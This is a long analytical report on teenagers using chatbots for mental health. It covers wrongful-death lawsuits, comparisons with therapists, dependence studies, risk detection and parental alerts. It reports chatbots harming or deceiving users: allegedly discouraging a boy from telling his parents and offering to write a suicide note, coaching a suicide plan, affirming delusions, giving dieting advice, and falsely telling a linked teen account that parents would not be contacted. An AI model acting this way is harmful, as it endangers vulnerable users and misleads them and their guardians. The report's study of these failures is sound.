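A simulation can show that a chatbot is capable of a bad reply, but not how often real teenagers get one. None of the studies in Zuromski and colleagues' review examined real conversations between young people and chatbots. Adults wrote the messages, almost always in English, and decided what counted as a good reply. A teenager might find a high-scoring reply patronising and close the app.

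In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people a week. If it had replied badly to 1% of them, that would have been about 12,000 people a week.

That estimate includes adults, so it does not show the rate among teenagers. It also counts only explicit signs, which leaves out many of the indirect disclosures that chatbots are most likely to miss. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare enough to be hard to measure, and that its figures might change as its methods improved.

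Simulations also can't show what a young person does after the conversation. Nagata and colleagues cite an experiment in which adolescents took more risks when an on-screen character encouraged them and fewer when it discouraged them, so a chatbot's approval could plausibly affect their behavior. This influence can also help. In a survey of students aged 18 or over who used a companion chatbot, 3% said it had prevented them from attempting suicide. People can be wrong about what stopped them, but a fair assessment of harm has to consider such cases.

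Tests with simulated teenagers also can't show whether a bad reply is better or worse than the help a real teenager would otherwise have had. Zuromski and colleagues found no studies that had followed young people over time to see whether chatbots changed their suicide risk or their willingness to seek help.

### The lawsuits over young people's deaths

Several families have sued chatbot companies over a child's death or suicidal crisis. Their complaints describe failures much like those in the tests, but give only one side's account. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused a young person's death.

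| Young person | Company sued | What the family alleges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer III, 14, Florida | Character.AI, Google | He died by suicide as a result of long, intimate conversations with characters | Settled |
| Adam Raine, 16, California | OpenAI | ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his parents and offered to write a suicide note | No reported verdict |
| Mathias Habib, 15, Lebanon | OpenAI | ChatGPT persuaded him that life was suffering | Filed October 2026 |
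| Girl of 13, North Carolina | Google | Gemini drew her into a dangerous obsession and "coached" her suicide plan | In federal court in California |

Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, sued in October 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US constitution. The ruling mattered for later families because a free speech defence could have ended many such cases early. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the case has since settled. No jury will therefore decide whether the characters contributed to the boy's death.

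Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In its court papers, the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company is still running its service while it looks for a buyer. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company, so families with unsettled claims may wait longer and recover less.

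Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Zuromski and colleagues present the allegations about his conversations as fact, but OpenAI disputes the family's account of why he died. That November, the company wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use. Both sides could be right about the messages, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and also discourage a boy from talking to his mother. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken over long conversations.

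Mathias Habib's family, by contrast, says the chatbot introduced the dark ideas. Their lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), allege that ChatGPT, unprompted, led a healthy boy into philosophical conversations that convinced him death was freedom. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, came up 32 times in three sessions. The lawyers add that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause. If that is right, it weakens any argument that he was already at risk. But young people often hide distress, so the lack of a history does not prove that he was well.

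In the North Carolina case, the girl was using Gemini on a school-issued laptop, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. Her parents allege that Google negligently supplied schools with a dangerous version. Parents may reasonably assume that someone has checked the software on a school computer, so the case could matter to many families who never chose a chatbot for their child.

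The three boys had talked to chatbots before they died, but whether the chatbots caused or contributed to their deaths is disputed. This is hard to settle for any individual because suicide usually has several causes, and teenagers who are already distressed are more likely to use chatbots. A civil court does not need certainty, however. In California, a family suing over a defective product generally has to show that the defect was a substantial factor in the harm, not that it was the only cause.

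By 1 December 2026, 33 lawsuits against OpenAI had joined a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Not all of them concern deaths or young people. Tech Justice Law filed two of them in October for people who say ChatGPT caused their psychosis and who are now recovering.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed suit in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states, including Arizona and Nebraska, filed separate suits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight October suits mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe without good grounds, and cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to keep them engaged. Because these claims centre on what OpenAI told the public, the states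 may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

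## What is lost when a chatbot takes the place of a therapist?

Even a chatbot that never gives a harmful reply leaves out much of what a therapist does. Suppose the 15-year-old who has felt low for weeks finally gets an appointment. The therapist asks about sleep, food, family, drugs and thoughts of suicide, and uses the answers to build a formulation, which explains why she has this problem now and what keeps it going. Perhaps she stopped seeing her friends after a break-up, so she broods all evening and is then too tired for school, where she might have made new friends. The formulation helps the therapist decide what to treat first.

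| What a therapist does | What current chatbots can do |
|---|---|
| Assesses the patient and explains the problem | Suggest a plausible explanation from what the user types |
| Notices appearance, manner and silence | Very little in a typed chat, though some can use a microphone or camera if the user allows it |
| Challenges the patient | Disagree if instructed to, but often give way |
| Plans treatment over months and changes it | Run a fixed programme, record mood scores and keep some details from earlier chats |
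| Works with family and school | Help write a message to a parent or teacher, and in a few cases alert an adult |
| Answers to a professional body | Nothing equivalent |

Chatbots come closest to matching a therapist when they explain a patient's problem. *The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, 2026), a review of generative AI in mental health care, cites a study in which ChatGPT wrote formulations that generally fitted the written cases. In another, GPT-4 organised psychiatric cases and suggested diagnoses and treatments well, but did worse than doctors at in-depth interviewing and at judging risk. Newer models may have narrowed that gap. But a written case already contains the facts that matter, and the hard part with a teenager who answers "fine" to everything is getting those facts.

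A therapist in the same room can see that a girl who says she is fine has lost weight or is wearing long sleeves in July. The therapist can also ask a question and watch her while waiting for the answer. A chatbot can't tell from a ten-minute silence in a typed chat whether she is crying or has gone to dinner.

Therapists also disagree with their patients on purpose, which Cavalera and colleagues call "calibrated mismatches". If a boy says his friends left him out because they hate him, a therapist might sympathise first, then ask whether any of them has been kind to him lately. The therapist has to choose a moment when he can bear the question. Chatbots tend to agree with users, which makes this kind of challenge harder for them. The reviewers add that even a well-trained chatbot's challenge may not feel authentic, because the chatbot has no life or point of view of its own. That is a theory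 about why challenges work, and patients might accept a good question from software just as readily.

The Woebot trial shows why it helps to have a person keep in touch with the family. Two teenagers in the chatbot group got worse, one with more anxiety and one with intrusive thoughts. Staff learned of both when they phoned the parents eight weeks after the start, when the teenagers had been without the app for a month.

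Accountability is harder to replace with better software. A clinical psychologist in Britain must register with the Health and Care Professions Council, which can strike them off. A chatbot has no such registration, though this protection has gaps for human therapists too, since anyone in Britain may call themselves a counsellor.

Real therapy often falls well short of this ideal. Gleason and colleagues cite evidence that the average course of CBT in ordinary practice lasts fewer than four sessions, although many programmes plan for 12 or more. A therapist who sees a teenager three times has little chance to adjust treatment over months.

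Trials that directly compare chatbots with therapists have had mixed results. Cavalera and colleagues conclude that human therapy remains more effective, based largely on a trial among 104 women with anxiety disorders in conflict zones. Anxiety fell in both groups, but more with therapists than with a chatbot called Friend. The women in therapy had three one-hour sessions a week, far more than most patients get.

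Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, studied 977 Israeli students aged 18 to 32. Over 12 weeks, anxiety fell among students who used Kai, a chatbot that draws on CBT and related therapies, and rose among those in face-to-face group therapy. However, it rose as much in the therapy group as on the waiting list, so this therapy was a weak comparison for anxiety.

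### Can a teenager form an alliance with software?

Psychologists call the cooperation between patient and therapist the working alliance. It consists of agreement on goals, agreement on the tasks that will achieve them, and a personal bond. Patients with a stronger alliance tend to do somewhat better in therapy. In the Woebot trial, Gleason and colleagues measured the alliance after four weeks with a 12-item questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, replacing the word "therapist" with "Woebot" for the chatbot group.

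| Part of the alliance | Woebot | CBT group leader |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 3.81 | 3.55 |
| Tasks | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Bond (median) | 4.30 | 4.25 |
| Overall | 3.73 | 3.63 |

The overall difference is about a seventh of a standard deviation, so the teenagers rated the two about equally. The questions on goals and tasks make sense for software, because a girl can judge whether an exercise deals with the problem she wants to solve. The questions on the bond make less sense, because they are about whether the therapist likes and respects the patient, and Woebot, which replied from a script, could not like anybody. A high bond score may mean that the teenager felt liked, or that she answered as she might about a character in a book.

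Feeling liked may still be useful if it keeps a teenager doing the exercises. But only the patient fills in the questionnaire, so it doesn't measure the therapist's side of the relationship. A therapist may worry about a patient between sessions and ring if she misses one. The two can also fall out and make up, which may teach a teenager who expects rejection that a relationship can survive an argument. Cavalera and colleagues accept that an alliance can develop with a digital programme, but argue that it means something different without a human therapist.

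The comparison was also fairly favorable to Woebot. The group leaders had four hours on video with several teenagers at once, while Woebot was available privately every day. A therapist who saw each teenager alone might have scored higher.

The two teenagers who got worse also said, without being asked, that they missed Woebot. Gleason and colleagues take this as a sign that the approach is powerful and suggest that some users may need it for longer. It could equally be a sign of dependence. Patients miss human therapists too, but a good therapist prepares them for the end of treatment.

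### Dependence and time with other people

Teenagers may lose more than adults when chatbots replace people, because they are still learning how relationships work, and a companion that never takes offence gives them little practice at apologising. The researcher Thao Ha argues in ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) that adolescents develop relationship skills through emotional exchanges with friends, partners and family.

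*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers, describes AI companions as a place to rehearse relationships and explore identity. It also describes attachments that displaced friends and disrupted schoolwork. People with a problem are more likely to post than people without one, so these accounts show what dependence can look like but not how common it is.

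Studies that follow the same people over time are better evidence of cause. The main one in adolescents, *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 3,843 Chinese pupils, with an average age of 13, in the spring and autumn of 2022. It found that distress predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later distress. The share of pupils who counted as dependent rose from 17% to 24%. Pupils whose depression score was one standard deviation higher in spring scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on dependence in autumn, after allowing for their earlier dependence. The association between earlier dependence and later depression was 0.018, too small to distinguish from zero even in a sample of this size.

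The pupils who used AI to escape problems or avoid being alone were more likely to become dependent on it, while those who used it for entertainment or information were not.

The study is a poor guide to companion chatbots, though. Its dependence scale covered AI of every kind, including voice assistants such as Siri. According to the paper, the questionnaire gave ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot as examples, but neither had been released in spring 2022, so either the dates or the quoted wording must be wrong. In any case, the pupils answered before confiding in generative chatbots had become common. Six months may also be too short for someone to lose friends over a habit.

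Longer studies of companion chatbots have followed only adults. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were heavy users at the follow-up spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The researchers suggest that the chatbot displaced human contact. But they measured time with other people only in the second survey, so people with few friends may have been the ones who kept chatting. Heavy use in the first survey did not by itself predict lower well-being a year later. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had also dropped out.

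*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increased chatbot use predicted more loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation, but it did not reliably predict feeling less connected on a broader, more stable measure of social connection. People who felt less connected on that broader measure did go on to use chatbots more.

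Experiments are better at isolating cause, but they have been short. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found that 21 days with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. In the four-week study *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), participants became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, socialised slightly less and felt slightly less lonely. Everyone in that study used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain the changes in loneliness and socialising.

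In adolescents, then, distress appears mainly to cause dependence on chatbots rather than result from it. Dependence could still cause distress, especially with companion chatbots, and the two could reinforce each other if a lonely teenager turns to a chatbot and then has less time for people. Shoshani and colleagues found that lonely students used Kai about twice as much as others and that their anxiety fell more. The people a chatbot helps most may therefore also be the most likely to depend on it. A therapist would normally try to help such a patient reach the point of no longer needing therapy.

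### Does feeling helped delay treatment?

Distress often pushes people to finally book an appointment, so a chat that relieves it may also postpone treatment. Over months, an illness could go untreated while every conversation seems to help. Zuromski and colleagues list this kind of delay among the main gaps in research on youth suicide risk. A chatbot could also bring treatment forward if it makes an appointment less frightening.

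Direct evidence is scarce. *AI Use for Mental Health Information and Professional Psychological Help-Seeking Intentions*, a survey of Saudi women, found that those who used AI more were less inclined to seek professional help. The survey had far fewer participants than planned, and women who already disliked the idea of therapy may have chosen AI for that reason. The Woebot trial can't show whether using a chatbot keeps people from seeking therapy either, because the team withdrew teenagers who started other therapy.

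The best test suggests that a chatbot can help people start treatment sooner. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports on 60 Australians aged 16 or over who were waiting for eating disorder treatment. Half had a 30-minute session with a rule-based chatbot that explained how eating disorders keep themselves going and why regular meals help. The other half got information sheets on the same topics. After a month, about half of each group had started treatment. By three months, 28 of the 30 chatbot users had started, compared with 21 of the 30 others.

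All 11 people who had not started by then had been offered an appointment, and all gave money as a reason for not taking it up. Four of the nine in the information group also doubted that they could recover. The chatbot may have prevented such doubts, since users' confidence in their ability to change rose right after the session, though it soon fell back. The numbers are also small, so the chatbot group may have had fewer people who were short of money by chance.

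This result shows that delay is not inevitable, but it is weak evidence about a teenager who confides in ChatGPT every night. The participants were 31 on average, and a doctor had already referred them. The chatbot was designed to prepare them for treatment and took half an hour. A companion chatbot doesn't lead up to an appointment, so delay is more plausible there, though still unproven.

### Is a chatbot better than nothing?

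The best argument for letting chatbots stand in for therapists is that some young people can't get therapy. For a teenager with no money, no clinic nearby or a two-year wait, the alternative may be no care at all, so it is fairer to compare a chatbot with that than with good therapy.

The argument that a chatbot is better than no help does not apply to everyone who uses one in place of a therapist. In a survey for the British charity Mind, 60% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health in the past year had done so instead of getting formal support, according to Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026). Only 18% of that group said they could not get formal support, while 31% preferred AI. Even people without a therapist may have other help, as most of the English students who used chatbots did. Whether a chatbot is better than no help also depends on the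 person's problem.

The argument for chatbots holds up well for mild distress. Students in the Kai trial had an average PHQ-9 depression score of about 8, below the usual threshold for concern. Over 12 weeks, depression scores fell by about 1 point among Kai users and rose by about 1 on the waiting list, and anxiety scores changed similarly. All the students were adults, and clinicians reviewed signs of acute distress, a safeguard ordinary chatbots usually lack. Even so, a young person with exam nerves or a broken heart has little to lose from using a reasonable chatbot, and most would get better anyway. The main risks are that talking to it becomes a nightly habit and that nobody notices if the distress gets worse.

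For young people with moderate depression, a chatbot is probably better than nothing but not enough on its own. Among Kai users who started at 10 or more on the PHQ-9, 46.5% had dropped below that threshold after 12 weeks. This was a larger share than on the waiting list, but more than half of the users had not dropped below it. In the Woebot trial, too, teenagers who started above the threshold were on average still above it after four weeks. Some of these young people will need longer therapy or medication, which a chatbot can't supply.

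The chatbot's value here therefore depends on the teenager staying on the waiting list for a therapist. The hospital in the Woebot trial handled this well, since its patients kept their place for individual treatment with no added delay. A girl who finds ChatGPT on her own is not on a waiting list. If her score falls from 14 to 11, she may feel much better and never learn that she still needs help.

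The trials offer almost no support for the argument when it comes to psychosis, eating disorders and suicidal risk, because they mostly left these patients out. Gleason and colleagues excluded teenagers with psychosis, an eating disorder or a suicidal plan, and those who had attempted suicide in the past year. Sharp and colleagues treated people with eating disorders, but only those whose doctors had judged them not to be at high medical or psychiatric risk.

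For someone with psychosis, a chatbot could be worse than nothing because it may agree with their delusions. Nagata and colleagues describe case reports in which a chatbot reinforced early symptoms, helped a user build a harmful story, or itself became the subject of a delusion. Case reports can't show how often this happens, or whether the person would have become ill anyway.

Eating disorder symptoms fell more among the Australians who used the scripted chatbot than among those who got information sheets. An earlier chatbot, Tessa, had also reduced young women's worries about weight and shape in a trial. But in June 2023, after its operators had modified it for wider public use, it gave dieting advice, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Someone with anorexia may also need regular weighing and blood tests, because starvation can damage the heart even while the patient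 insists she feels fine.

A chatbot is least able to replace a therapist when a young person is at risk of suicide. When a young person discloses suicidal thoughts, clinicians judge how immediate the danger is and contact emergency services if necessary. They may also write a safety plan that lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to call, and sets out how to limit access to anything the young person might use to attempt suicide. A chatbot can help write the plan, but it can't carry out physical steps such as locking away medication.

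Human support has limits too. Zuromski and colleagues report that dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage intense emotions, reduces suicidal thoughts in young people, but that evidence for most other psychological treatments is weak. Text-based crisis services staffed by humans reduce distress in the short term, but nobody has shown that they reduce suicidal behaviour.

Chatbots can also make things worse. In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents that Nagata and colleagues cite, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Researchers could not check the conversations, but the share is high enough to be a concern.

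A teenager in immediate danger also usually has an alternative to a chatbot. In most rich countries an emergency department will see a suicidal 15-year-old the same night, even where the wait for therapy is a year, and a chatbot that keeps her talking until morning could keep her from getting that care. The case for a chatbot is stronger for a teenager who would otherwise tell nobody, or who lives hours from a hospital. A chatbot might then be better than silence if it persuades her to tell an adult she trusts.

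## How can a chatbot recognise danger and bring in a person?

A chatbot can't take a suicidal teenager to hospital, so its most useful role in an emergency is to involve someone who can, which developers call escalation. The software has to detect the risk, ask the teenager about it and offer a helpline. In some services it also alerts a clinician or parent, who then has to reach the teenager and check that help has arrived.

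### Detecting the risk

The simplest method is for software to compare each message with a list of words and phrases and treat any match as a warning. Clinicians can read the whole list in advance, so they know what will trigger a warning. But this method doesn't take meaning into account. A list that includes "kill myself" would flag a joke about an ugly school uniform, but miss a girl who mentions that she has given away her guitar.

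A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to belong to a category, such as suicidal risk. It can flag sentences that are not on any list. Developers choose the score at which it raises an alert. Setting that score lower catches more teenagers in danger but also raises more false alarms.

Developers can also rely on the language model that writes the replies to recognise danger. The model has the whole conversation, so in principle it could connect the guitar with a later remark about a letter. In tests by Common Sense Media (2025), though, general-purpose chatbots looked for medical explanations of psychiatric emergencies or were distracted by minor details. A separate classifier is a useful backup because a long, affectionate conversation is less likely to affect its assessment.

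### How the Woebot trial handled it

Gleason and colleagues describe escalation in unusual detail in their trial of Woebot with 13- to 17-year-olds. When a message matched Woebot's word list, the chatbot reminded the teenager that it was not a crisis service, listed helplines and asked whether they were in crisis. If the teenager said yes, Woebot told them that someone on the hospital's care team would be in touch and sent a secure alert to a licensed clinician, who was on call day and night.

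The clinician then assessed the danger and could bring in emergency services. In the trial's protocol, by Chiauzzi, Robinson and colleagues (2023), the clinician contacts the teenager, but the published results describe a call to the parent or other caregiver. Families knew about the alerts before they joined. The trial admitted only teenagers with a relative who could help plan for their safety, so it excluded the hardest cases, teenagers without such a relative.

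Over four weeks, the 71 Woebot users set off the system three times, and all three were false alarms. One teenager wanted help for a friend, and another asked about the gift card for completing questionnaires. The third typed something about "dyed" hair, which matched the word "dye". The paper attributes the third alarm to a misinterpreted prompt, so that teenager may have misunderstood the question about being in crisis. The message about the friend may still have deserved a reply from a person.

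These were false positives, meaning alarms without danger, although the researchers call them "false-negative results" and find the small number reassuring. A false negative would be a teenager in danger whom the system missed. The trial had little chance of revealing one, because the hospital sent anyone with suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks straight to individual treatment. The trial therefore can't show how many at-risk teenagers the word list would catch.

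Four teenagers actually got worse during the eight-week study, including one in the CBT group who self-harmed. Staff learned of three cases through routine phone calls to parents and of the fourth through an unprompted report. Two of the four had been using Woebot but no longer had the app by then, so the list could not have helped.

### Why most alerts are false

A 2026 pilot of a newer system also produced only alerts that needed no action. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 125 adults aged 21 to 67 used a generative chatbot for two weeks while a classifier monitored every conversation. The company had set the classifier to be highly sensitive. Ten people (8%) triggered an alert, five for possible harm to themselves, two for harm to others and three for harm from others. Clinicians reviewed all ten within two hours and decided that none needed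 a phone call.

The five self-harm alerts came from people who had either mentioned death in another context, such as a panic attack or a relative, or mentioned a risk factor such as feeling like a burden. The alerts were reasonable to check, but the study had excluded anyone with recent suicidal thoughts, so real emergencies should have been rare.

False alerts outnumber real ones mainly because danger is uncommon. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations and the user is at risk in 1% of them. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% flags 90 of the 100 conversations where the user is at risk. If its specificity is 95%, it correctly ignores 95% of the other 9,900 conversations but wrongly flags the remaining 495.

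| | User at risk | User not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts (15%) are real. The detector wrongly flags just 5% of the people who are not at risk, but they outnumber the people at risk by 99 to 1, so they account for the other 495 alerts.

If a clinician needs ten minutes to read each flagged conversation, 585 alerts would take nearly 100 hours, or about two and a half weeks of full-time work. A school district that had those 10,000 conversations over a 13-week term would get about nine alerts a school day. One counsellor could probably read them but would have less time for pupils. Alerts would also arrive at night, when no counsellor is at work.

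The assumptions matter a great deal. In the adult pilot, participants had a median of seven sessions, so only about 1% of sessions set off an alert. If a detector could match that rate and still catch 90 of the 100 people at risk, nearly half of its alerts would be correct. The pilot can't show whether this is possible, because none of its participants were known to be at risk.

Danger is rarer still among users of a general-purpose chatbot. If 0.15% of users are at risk, in line with OpenAI's weekly estimate for ChatGPT, the same detector would produce 13 or 14 real alerts and about 500 false ones for every 10,000 users. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 740 people who were not at risk, instead of one in 20.

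A follow-up question can screen out many of the false alerts. Suppose the chatbot asks all 585 flagged users whether they are in crisis, and 80% of those at risk say yes, along with 10% of the others. Staff would then get about 122 alerts, of which 72 (59%) would be real. But the chatbot would miss 28 of the 100 people at risk instead of 10, because some would deny being in crisis. Woebot reduced the harm from such denials by giving the helplines before it asked the question.

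Parents need to know that an alert means danger is more likely, not certain. In the example, the chance rises from one in 100 to nearly one in six. That is easily high enough to justify a calm conversation that evening, but a parent who bursts in with accusations will most likely be confronting a teenager who is not in danger and may, for example, have been writing about a song. After two or three false alarms, the parent may start to ignore the alerts.

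### Asking questions and naming a helpline

A good follow-up question also shows how urgent the danger is. A clinician who hears about a deep cut asks whether it is still bleeding and whether anyone else is at home.

In 2026, ChatGPT largely stopped asking questions when teenagers sent messages that suggested danger, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The group's testers sent the same messages from accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after OpenAI launched its teen version in August. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the messages warranted a crisis resource. Nearly every reply to these messages contained a question before the launch, but only 13% did afterwards. When one message said that a friend had sent a picture of a cut, said goodbye and stopped answering, the reply did not ask where the friend was.

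The replies also pointed to professional help less often, though more of them encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult.

| What the reply included | Before the teen version | After |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |

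The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77% for messages about suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% for messages about depression. Replies to matched messages also became harder to read, going from about an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level. The teen settings may not be the cause, since the model itself may have changed between the two rounds. The psychiatrists judged much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before.

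Giving hotline numbers more often would not always help. The testers also sent 30 messages about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that did not warrant a crisis resource, and ChatGPT supplied one for 27 of them. Someone who sees a hotline number after every question about concentration may not read it in a crisis.

Asking a question does little good if the chatbot accepts any denial. When a tester told ChatGPT about going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to have been joking, it agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory, although it still suggested talking to an adult. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, an assessment with Stanford psychiatrists, found that Wysa's consumer app let a teenager leave its suicide pathway after a single denial. Wysa's chief executive replied that this version is a self-help tool for adults and not a crisis service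 (Prothero, 2026, *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing*).

In the Surgo Health survey of Americans aged 13 to 24, 41% of those who had used generative AI for their mental health did not report that it had encouraged them to seek professional help or crisis services, Surgo's Shums Alikhan told Hepburn. MindSite News describes this as chatbots failing "41% of the time", but the figure is a share of people, probably only about 65 of them, rather than of conversations. Some may have forgotten a suggestion, and others may not have needed one. Still, a chatbot can easily include a sentence about where to find help when someone turns to it about their own mental health.

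### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI introduced alerts for parents in September 2025. If its systems flag talk of suicide, self-harm or violence on a teenager's account, a parent with a linked account can get an email, text or phone notification. The company added eating disorders to the list of flagged topics in August 2026. It also decided to tell linked parents when a teenager breaks its rules on violence, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*.

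Adults have a separate system, which users under 18 can't use. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user can nominate one adult, such as a sister or a friend, who must accept the role. When software flags a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start the conversation. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a short message without any of the chat.

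Meta announced in July 2026 that it would alert parents when a teenager discussed suicide or self-harm with its chatbot, Meta AI, according to Constantin's *Meta will alert parents to teens' self-harm chats with AI* (2026). ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026) adds that the new tools include emergency response features.

The only detailed test of these systems with teenage accounts was discouraging. Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen new ChatGPT accounts, linked each to a parent account, and played four fictional teenagers who talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour. No parent account got an alert. Longer testing on two other accounts, with hundreds of messages on many conditions, produced four alerts. One arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure and another three days after it. The other two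 arrived within an hour but did not show when the conversation had taken place. No further alerts followed when the testers continued.

OpenAI said the test did not "accurately reflect" how the safeguards work, because accounts may need to be linked for about three hours before alerts become active, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI updated its help page after reading a draft of the assessment. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts that sent no alerts had been linked for longer than the delay OpenAI gave.

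The testers concluded that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations, not on how serious any one message is. The evidence for this is weak, because one of the four alerts dates from 28 August, three days after that round of testing began. The accounts that produced alerts were also paid, while those that produced none were on the free version. Whatever the cause, a parent who linked accounts and trusted the alerts could have received none while their child talked about suicide for an hour.

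Teenagers also choose whether to link their accounts, and can unlink them at any time. Some teenagers never enter the teen system because they register as adults. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds for a week and said outright that they were 13, but ChatGPT never switched them to the teen version.

None of this shows what happens after an alert arrives. A test account has no real parent, so researchers can't see whether a parent would read the message, know what to say or get the child to a doctor. Neither company has an obvious way to find out. In the Woebot trial, by contrast, a clinician spoke to the family.

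### When an alert could cause harm

There is a strong case for alerting parents who are kind and have no idea that anything is wrong. Many suicidal teenagers tell no one, and a parent who is alerted can remove medication from the bathroom, stay up with the child and insist on an appointment. For these families, alerts are worth having even if several are false for each real one.

Other parents are part of the danger. One of the fictional teenagers in the ChatGPT test was a 14-year-old girl who lived with an abusive father after her mother's death. She wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. If the alerts had worked, one would presumably have gone to him. Milder cases are probably more common, such as a gay teenager whose parents don't know, or a girl whose family would punish her for cutting herself.

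Survey evidence suggests that young people who use chatbots are more likely than others to have parents like these. Sgaier reports that young people whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help were two to three times as likely as others to have used AI for their mental health. Some of these parents might respond better to an official message than they did to their child, but others would not.

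Alerts may also discourage other teenagers from confiding. Young people avoid counsellors partly because they expect them to call their parents, and some turn to chatbots because nobody will call the police. If they learn that a chatbot reports them, they may choose their words more carefully, move to one that doesn't, or say nothing. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, so it is unclear whether alerts help more teenagers than they deter.

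Keeping alerts secret would be a poor way to avoid that problem. In Common Sense Media's test, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old's account that it would not contact parents, although the account was linked to a parent and alerts were on. A teenager who believed this and then faced an angry father would have good reason never to confide in a chatbot again. Woebot was more honest, telling teenagers about the alerts when they joined and again before it sent one.

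Better design can reduce the conflict. A trained person who reviews each case first can call child protection services instead of a violent father. If teenagers could choose which adult to alert, as OpenAI already allows users over 18 to do, a girl could name an aunt or a school nurse. Some would name a friend their own age or nobody, so the company would still need a fallback. A reviewer would be safer than an automatic message to a parent.

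### Services that link a chatbot to staff

Some American schools use services with staff available to respond. Alongside serves more than 100,000 pupils in 19 states, and Sonar more than 25,000 young people in nine, according to Common Sense Media.

At Sonar, pupils text human "wellbeing coaches", while software suggests replies and flags concerns. YPulse's *A human-AI texting service is attempting to fill the void* (2025) reports that staff monitor 15 to 25 chats at a time. In a crisis, a coach keeps talking to the pupil, tells them that someone is contacting their emergency contact, and informs the school. If Sonar can't reach the contact, it notifies the local authorities. Coaches can also judge that calling a particular parent would be unsafe.

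When a pupil's conversation with Alongside's chatbot becomes risky, the chatbot asks a set of structured questions and sends the answers to school counsellors and administrators. It tells the pupil that these staff will see the answers but not the earlier conversation, asks whether the pupil wants to add a message, and stays in the chat. A pupil who sends more than 60 messages in three hours temporarily loses access.

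When testers staged psychiatric crises on Sonar and Alongside, a person phoned the account's guardian within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. This was far better than ChatGPT's record, but the testers used only one account for Sonar and three for Alongside, and the published summary does not say whether they tested either service in the middle of the night. According to Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), the group behind the tests takes funding from industry, including makers of products it assesses.

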